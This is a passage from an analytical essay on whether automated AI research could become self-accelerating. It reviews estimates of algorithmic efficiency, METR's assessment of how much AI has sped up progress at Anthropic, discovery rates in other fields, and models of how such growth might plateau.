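Earlier research estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which discoveries were responsible. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they studied made training 7.9 times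 more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. The feedback argument assumes that gains multiply, but here efficiency doubled only about two-thirds as many times as that assumption predicts.

The team then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of neural network for language, at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2017 gives about 77 times. A later change, a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text, also mattered more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023. These two changes produced 88% of the doublings in that gain, and everything else combined contributed a factor of about 2.6.

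When gains depend on scale, measured progress also depends on the baseline. If a company had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and discovered nothing afterwards, its advantage over the LSTM would still have grown every year as its computing power increased. Its algorithms would therefore seem to keep improving if measured against the LSTM, but not if measured against the Transformer.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as computers grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at one fixed, fairly small scale. The research effort is the same in both cases, so r falls by nearly half. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to about 1, before accounting for scarce experiments. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the Transformer, and an automated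 field might not find another improvement that large.

The evidence for such a steep reduction has gaps. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolations. Progress at small scale can also be fast when people work on it. In a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's accuracy, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in about two years. Some of that speedup came from using chips more fully. Gundlach and colleagues' measure excludes such gains because it counts calculations instead of minutes, but a company with fixed hardware would still benefit from them.

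Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests in its notes that larger computers may let researchers test algorithms that nobody could usefully test before. If companies automated research after a large increase in computing power, the AI systems might start with many undiscovered improvements to find. Historical estimates of r would then be a poor guide, and could be either too high or too low.

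### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates two separate returns instead of treating better AI as extra copies. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when research effort doubles once. Capability returns are defined the same way, but for the most research that would be possible with unlimited AI labour. This limit rises as AI takes over tasks that only people could do.

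Both have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware with a fixed human staff. Efficiency gains alone would leave the tasks that still need humans as a bottleneck, and capability gains alone would spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

For efficiency returns, the paper divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. It averages four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the cost of running models, since that cost determines how much AI labour a company can afford. The result is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The four estimates on their own would give very different answers:

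| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of answering graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. The paper uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46% of that growth to better software. It assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond any length. Under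 these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, so if people were doing 50% of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20%.

This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation relies on only 15 test tasks longer than four hours. If it instead used all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling would automate about 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns would fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

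In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. According to the paper, this figure should not be read as a probability, because the input ranges only reflect scattered published evidence. Efficiency had the weaker return in 80% of cases, which is a more robust result. Knowing efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

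Efficiency returns would be about 0.8 instead of 1.07 under Ho and Whitfill's weighted measure of effort, which includes computing power for experiments. Capability returns don't account for superhuman judgement, because a model that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues approach the same question through the effect of better models on research productivity. Their feedback loop has three parts:

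1. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient.
2. More efficient algorithms make models more capable.
3. More capable models add to research effort.

Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% gain in efficiency leads, through the whole loop, to a further gain of more than 1%. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that 1% more research effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. They also assume that 1% more efficiency raises a model's capability as much as 1% more computing power in training. Models trained with 1% more computing power score about 0.065 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

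To complete the loop, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence for the third part. Cunningham and his co-authors make a rough estimate starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

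The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. The fourfold figure is the staff's own impression, which Cunningham and his co-authors think is very likely an overestimate. It also came from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Making staff four times as productive doesn't quadruple total research effort, because experiments still need computing power.

The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and his co-authors list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows their calculation repeated for each estimate, with the other inputs unchanged.

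| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First stage of training, small scale | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, frontier scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | First stage of training, the value they use | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. The threshold would be higher if companies' research effort has been growing faster than threefold since coding agents became common. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could shift some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

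An average can also hide a recent increase in the gain per point. If productivity rose by only 30% over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 15% per point. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the loop was probably not self-sustaining but has been getting stronger.

### Picking the low apples

The models above treat the response to research effort as fairly smooth. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect it to come in steps. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly, while an AI agent picks quickly but only up to a certain height. If agents can reach a fraction h of the apples, then:

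apples remaining = h × e^(−p−q) + (1 − h) × e^(−p)

Here p is the amount of human picking so far and q is the amount of agent picking, each adjusted for speed. More agent picking shrinks only the first term. If h is 0.4 and humans pick nothing, agents can clear at most 40% of the tree, no matter how many copies a company runs.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and only AI agents pick them. Each month, the agents pick half the apples within reach. Every four months, a better model arrives that can reach higher.

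| Model | Apples within reach | Picked in each of its four months | Total picked by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | 37.5 |
| Second | 60 | 11.3, 5.6, 2.8, 1.4 | 58.6 |
| Third | 80 | 10.7, 5.4, 2.7, 1.3 | 78.7 |

Progress jumps with each model and then flattens, like a staircase. If companies adopted each model gradually, each step would also start slowly and look like a small S-curve. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the first four months would find a ceiling of about 40 apples, which is the limit for the first model rather than for the whole tree.

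In practice, total progress might look smooth. Companies release models often and keep improving the software around them, people use AI to speed up their own work, and each human discovery can put further discoveries within the agents' reach.

Cunningham and Shetty take their evidence from optimisation tasks. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by 11%. The changes were mostly adjustments to existing settings. In the GPT-2 contest, Muon, a new training method developed by people, cut the time by 21%, while two AI contributions saved about 1% each by replacing slow code and combining operations. Agents have done better on other tasks. Google's AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster,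 and another system beat the best human version of a program used in AlphaFold by more than 15%.

These examples suggest that agents in early 2026 could improve on expert work but rarely found deep ideas. They don't show how much later models could achieve. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that what the agents could add was worth about a week of skilled work, and in another about a month, so even the size of the initial gain is uncertain.

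A later METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, measured the flattening more directly. Agents working on the GPT-2 contest found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending in a run. Contributors to the contest estimated that human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The returns to human effort fell much more slowly than the agents' returns did. The agents' results came from a single run on one heavily optimised task.

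If this pattern holds more widely, estimates of r from human research won't carry over directly to automated research. Doubling the number of human researchers speeds up the search for all possible improvements, whereas doubling the number of agents only makes them run out sooner of the improvements they can find. The loop can still sustain itself if enough improvements lie just beyond the agents' current abilities. If ten new improvements let a company build a model that can find twelve more, each step is larger than the last. If the new model can find only eight more, the steps shrink, and people have to find the next improvements.

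## What has happened since AI began to do AI research

Most estimates of r come from research that people did. AI agents now do enough of the work at leading companies that outsiders can look for an effect on the pace of progress. METR made the most detailed attempt in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work, interviewed around fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models themselves.

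Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They based this conclusion partly on evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish.

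The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

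METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff did not agree on AI's share. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone would raise the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of that outcome below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

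METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this judgement covers only the next year. Readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, the estimates of algorithmic progress and several intermediate measures. Anyone estimating r for research that AI has partly automated would need those figures. Even the redacted evidence might not settle whether progress will level off, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

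Anthropic's own estimate had been slightly lower. Its public risk report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

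### A single jump or a faster trend

A doubled average over one year could come from a lasting change in pace or from one unusually good model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and the same pace before and after it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, written after Mythos appeared, suggests that model size could explain such a jump. Mythos seems to belong to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's previous best, so progress could slow again once training compute returned to its trend. The article also warns that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

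The unreleased models make a single jump less likely, because they kept scoring above the old trend after Mythos. Including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader refitted METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and found that the data fit well if the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if Mythos is allowed ten weeks to affect research. These fits use a handful of models with large error bars, so they don't settle the size of the lasting change, but they suggest that part of the 1.9 could be a one-time gain. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the change look larger than it was.

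Data from other developers point to a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several types of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The paper attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented that method without any help from AI. The method could also speed up progress for a few years and then stop producing gains, much as Rescher expects of a new generation of instruments.

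An overall trend can accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. An index of the best models can accelerate in the same way when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead.

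### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If METR's estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more in three steps. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

1. *From capability to software.* Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better algorithms had to supply all the extra progress in capability. If the two had contributed equally before, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

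2. *From software to labour.* Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution is 1, so research effort is the square root of their product. Without extra experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.

3. *From starting to continuing.* Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the same pace takes more and more labour to maintain. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, which leaves AI to supply the difference. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary labour uplift at perhaps 10.

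Cotra describes a labour uplift of 10 as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times the staff would not have the same effect, because people would get in one another's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched the speed-up by hiring any number of people.

Jones's equation makes the third step more exact. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and now improves at twice that pace. After six months it is 1.73 times as high as it would have been at the old pace. If r and λ are both 1, each percentage gain then takes 1.73 times as much effort. Improving at twice the pace therefore takes about 3.5 times the effort the company would otherwise have needed, which requires about 12 times the labour (3.5 squared).

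| Time at twice the old pace | Labour uplift needed if r = 1 | Labour uplift needed if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 12 | 7 |
| 12 months | 36 | 12 |

If returns to labour were constant and nothing else limited progress, people working ten times as fast would make progress ten times as fast. Getting only twice the progress is therefore a sign of diminishing returns. Part of the gap arises because ideas get harder to find. The rest arises because training compute and experiments did not speed up with the staff, and a company could reduce that part by buying more chips.

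Cotra's figure isn't evidence for this, since she assumed diminishing returns to calculate it. The independent evidence is a set of informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. Brinsa reports that the average vote in October put the speed-up from the company's best model at about 12-fold, though METR gave the polls little weight. If the staff overestimated their speed, the gap would be smaller and so would the diminishing returns. Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, it would fit an r of 1 after six months or an r of 2 after a year, so it could not show how steeply returns diminish.

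### A lower estimate from lines of code

Thomas Kwa, also at METR, estimated the uplift from the amount of code merged instead of from opinions. His analysis, which METR's *Notes* dates to July 2026, starts from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with coding, and coding combines with other work as labour does with experiments in Cotra's second step, then their total output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

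Kwa finds an uplift close to 2.8 whether or not coding can easily replace other work. If it can't, researchers will spend their freed time on other tasks, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to have written eight times as much code. If it can, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code.

The amount of code is the weak point in this estimate, because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function, and people ask it for scripts they would never have bothered to write. If AI code were 1.8 times as long as it needed to be, an eightfold increase would be only 4.4-fold, and the uplift would fall to 2.1. The estimate could also be too low, because Kwa leaves out any help AI gives with choosing experiments or interpreting results.

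If training compute and algorithms had contributed equally to progress, reversing Cotra's first two steps implies that an uplift of 2.8 makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is well below METR's estimate, but Kwa's data are from the spring. The two estimates are compatible if the speed-up grew over the summer. dprkay also reads the index as showing a growing speed-up, of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and 2 only recently.

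### Whether the loop is getting stronger

A faster pace doesn't by itself mean progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis of a software intelligence explosion, separates the feedback loop into three links: better models add research labour, more labour adds research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings strengthen the first link considerably, since a moderate rise in capability came with a large rise in labour.

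Compute would act as a bottleneck at the second link. If labour were useless without a matching increase in experiments, a burst of AI labour would have changed very little. Davidson therefore thinks a doubled pace rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, but not the version he always found more plausible, in which compute becomes a constraint later. He changed his view of the third link only slightly, and concludes that an explosion on fixed hardware "still could go either way".

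Even Davidson's limited conclusion about bottlenecks depends on experiments having stayed scarce. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, compute would account for 45% of the speed-up. Subtracting compute's share from METR's 80% would leave 44% for AI labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that labour's share is below half. Compute that a company buys because of AI is still part of a feedback loop, but chip supply limits how fast that loop can run.

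The polls don't suggest a self-sustaining loop either. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year. Even if AI gave no help in October 2025, a 12-fold uplift spread over 29 points is about 9% per point. That is below the 15% threshold that Cunningham and his co-authors calculated, assuming that a point means about the same on both indexes.

### Discoveries outside AI companies

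If AI has sped up research in general, discoveries should be coming faster in other fields too, and results in those fields are public. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered every series of discoveries they could find and looked for a change in slope around January 2026.

The clearest change is in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. The table converts each part-year count to an annual rate.

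| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The number of severe flaws found has generally grown less than the number of minor ones. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the number of flaws found rose 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while attackers' use of flaws rose 10%. That use may still catch up, because attackers can start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is found.

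Optimisation, where researchers make a program or method more efficient, resembles AI research more closely. Cunningham and Rush collected seven series and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish, the source of the best-measured r, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. Its only update credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. An AI system set the speed record for training an image classifier on a small standard dataset, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before. AI has made five contributions in the contest to match GPT-2, and they account for a small share of the contest's progress.

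Cunningham and Rush find this somewhat puzzling, since AI systems have beaten the best known results on several individual optimisation problems. They suggest that people may have spent much more money on finding vulnerabilities, that AI may be better at some kinds of discovery, or that the data may be too poor to reveal a change. Secrecy could also explain it, and would reconcile the flat public series with METR's estimate for Anthropic. A company has good reason to keep a better training method secret, but it usually reports a flaw in Firefox so that somebody can fix it. Still, anyone with an AI agent can contribute to Stockfish and the GPT-2 contest. The steady pace of progress on both is evidence that cheap AI labour does not speed up every well-measured search, even when a program can check the results.

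### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics needs few experiments, so compute for testing ideas should limit it less than it limits AI research. It also has lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up before AI could solve any of them. By August 2026 AI had helped solve three problems from the lists that Cunningham and Rush checked. One, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list, was the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial functions, which Alpöge and Claude Fable refuted in three or more dimensions. The other two came from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems, though AI settled only half of one of them.

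Cunningham and Rush consider the acceleration likely but hard to measure, because famous problems are rare. For example, mathematicians solved 13 of the problems on Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more were at least partly solved between December 2025 and mid-August 2026. If the old rate had continued and solutions arrived at random, the chance of three or more in that time would have been about one in nine.

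The collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős is much larger, and the number solved by AI rose sharply in 2026. But the collection's dates are rough, and the pace of solutions had already risen in 2024 for reasons Cunningham and Rush can't explain.

The number of papers also rose. Mathematicians posted 377 combinatorics papers to arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that arXiv papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that errors in mathematical theorems had not become less common since 2022. Output per author had grown, mostly through larger teams. Brand's data stop before the summer, and neither set of counts measures how important the results are.

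Nobody can yet tell whether the famous solutions are a burst or the start of a sustained rise. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, a new AI system quickly solves the old problems within its reach, and then solutions slow until a better system arrives. Several better systems appeared during 2026, so a series of short bursts would look like a steady rise in yearly totals. Monthly counts of a single system's solutions would distinguish the two. If the system stopped producing solutions a few months after release while people kept giving it new problems, the rise would depend on the next system.

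Progress on a fixed list of problems will also follow an S-curve, whatever happens in mathematics as a whole, because the list runs out. Once AI has solved 90 of Green's 100 problems, the rate on that list has to fall, even if mathematicians are posing and solving harder problems faster than ever. The number of AI-solved problems from old lists could therefore level off soon.

### How much one year can say about a plateau

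The same difficulty applies to AI capabilities. Suppose Anthropic's index rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points in the year after. Four different futures fit that history equally well:

| What happens next | Total gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra gain was a single jump, and the old pace returns | 29 | 44 | 59 |
| The faster pace continues | 29 | 58 | 87 |
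| The pace doubles every year | 29 | 87 | 203 |
| The pace halves every year | 29 | 44 | 51 |

Only the last path levels off, at a total of 58 points. After two years, it would still be indistinguishable from a single jump followed by ordinary progress. As with paper counts, data from the years of rapid growth are almost no help in predicting where growth will end.

The year's events are evidence against forecasts that the slowdown would already have started, such as Jin and colleagues' estimate that AI's growth would peak in 2024. They also make continued acceleration more believable than it was in 2025, because at least one company seems to have sped up while AI took over more of its research.

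Scores could also level off before the research does. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its models already answer most questions correctly. Once models have solved nearly every task on a test, their scores flatten however fast the models are improving. The index combines many benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, but this works only while somebody keeps adding harder ones.

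## Where growth would stop, and how it would get there

AI research could accelerate and still level off later. A given set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best AI researcher, and software improvements have to end there at the latest. People who expect an explosion usually accept this, so they disagree with people who expect a plateau about how high the limit is and how quickly research would approach it.

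*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, notes that friction in natural systems usually slows growth long before it could become infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. The report says it is unknown when this would happen to automated AI research. Genewein and colleagues hope that researchers will find "recursive improvement scaling laws" that predict the plateau from early data, but such laws would face the same problem as curves fitted to early paper counts. Ord is more pessimistic about such predictions. He argues that whether growth would ever become infinite depends on the returns at every future level of capability, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

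### Generation time

Generation time is how long one round of the feedback loop takes, from an AI improvement to the further improvement it makes possible. The standard equations leave it out because they treat growth as continuous, as if every small gain immediately sped up the search for the next one. But a company usually has to design, train and test a new model before the model can help with research.

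Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that duration. Those steps are too short to matter, but steps in AI research can be much longer. An AI agent may improve the software around itself in seconds, while a better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

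If generation time can't fall below one month, a year contains at most twelve rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, even if every round adds a thousand times as much as the one before. For capability to become infinite by some date, the loop has to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so generation time has to shrink towards zero.

The time each round takes also has to shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a limited time. They fit if each round takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 36-month example. If later rounds instead take a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first round's time, the total time grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

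A value of r above 1 is therefore not enough for a singularity, although growth can still be faster than exponential. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would outpace any exponential but never become infinite. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord describes a path with four phases. Progress starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, then settles into a much faster exponential once the generation time can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off as capability nears a ceiling.

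In this invented example, people complete three year-long rounds of research, each of which doubles capability. AI then makes each round half as long as the one before, until a round takes six weeks. The ceiling on capability is a million times the starting level, and each round's percentage gain shrinks as capability approaches that ceiling, as in the logistic equation.

| Phase | Rounds | Length of each round | Time at the end | Capability at the end |
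|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-paced exponential | 1–3 | 12 months | 3 years | 8 |
| Acceleration | 4–6 | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | 3.9 years | 64 |
| Machine-paced exponential | 7–17 | 1.5 months | 5.25 years | about 123,000 |
| Plateau | 18–23 | 1.5 months | 6 years | just under 1 million |

Without the floor on round length, the rounds would keep getting shorter and capability would reach its ceiling by the end of year 4. With the floor, capability is only 128 times its starting level by then. The floor delays the plateau by about two years but doesn't lower it.

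The plateau also comes with little warning. At the end of year 5, capability is at 3% of its ceiling and growing about 250-fold a year, but a year later growth has almost stopped.

The machine-paced phase is exponential only if each round improves capability by a fixed percentage. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once the generation time reached its minimum. Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible, but doesn't estimate how long any phase would last. He also warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if the curve kept the same shape. A constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

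### How harder research can end the acceleration

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a loop that can start to amplify itself and later stop. It uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow:

reproduction number = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress, not the elasticity of substitution. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 10%, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 4% harder. The reproduction number is then 5/4, or 1.25. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

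This threshold resembles the one for r. But r is constant in the standard model, whereas the reproduction number can change as research advances. It rises when companies get better at turning AI's research into better models, and falls when the current approach starts to run out of improvements.

The length of the development cycle limits how fast the effects can grow. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effects of an improvement can't double in less than six months, however much research a company does. In the simplest version of the model, extra staff or computing power speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number.

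Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, all with the same ceiling and a six-month delay. The baseline has no feedback and takes 24 years to get halfway to the ceiling, a figure based loosely on expert surveys about when AI will match people. Capability is measured on a logarithmic scale. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from Burtsev's formula.

| Feedback | Peak reproduction number | Years to half the ceiling | Years to four-fifths of the ceiling |
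|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Moderate | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

With moderate feedback, the reproduction number is only slightly above 1, and it drops below 1 again about 30% of the way to the ceiling. Even so, the field reaches four-fifths of the ceiling in about a quarter of the baseline time, so a short period of self-amplification can make a large, lasting difference.

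Burtsev built a ceiling into the equations, so the simulations don't show that AI research has one. He also chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, since nobody has measured them directly. The model shows that very different paths can lead to the same plateau. In the model, companies that adopt one another's improvements can also be above the threshold together even if none would be alone, so studying a single company could miss part of the loop.

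### What could set the ceiling

Ord lists the limits of intelligence itself as one of several possible ceilings on growth, though discussions of intelligence explosions sometimes assume it is the only one. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that favoured its opponent, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. Genewein and colleagues add limits from physics, logic and the theory of computation, but warn that these are a poor guide to what AI could do in practice. For example, perfect chess would require an impossibly large search, but programs can play extremely well without it.

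Limited resources could stop growth at a lower level. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. The type of technology used could set an even lower limit. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use computing power poorly.

Training data could also run short, especially for skills that people rarely put into words. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. But a model can use extra computing power to improve its answers, and its successor can then train on the improved ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in a similar way. Games have clear winners, though, and Ord expects that progress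 may stall in areas where nobody can reliably score the results.

Growth could stop before reaching any of these limits because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. In the apple-picking model, for instance, the agents run out of improvements they can reach while many others remain.

Research might still speed up even if individual AI systems levelled off near human ability. Companies could run millions of copies, and Genewein and colleagues think such groups might outperform any human organisation. They conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines better algorithms with more and better hardware, is growing tenfold a year. They leave open which problems a large group of human-level systems could solve.

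### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates the room for improvement in software, chip technology and chip production.

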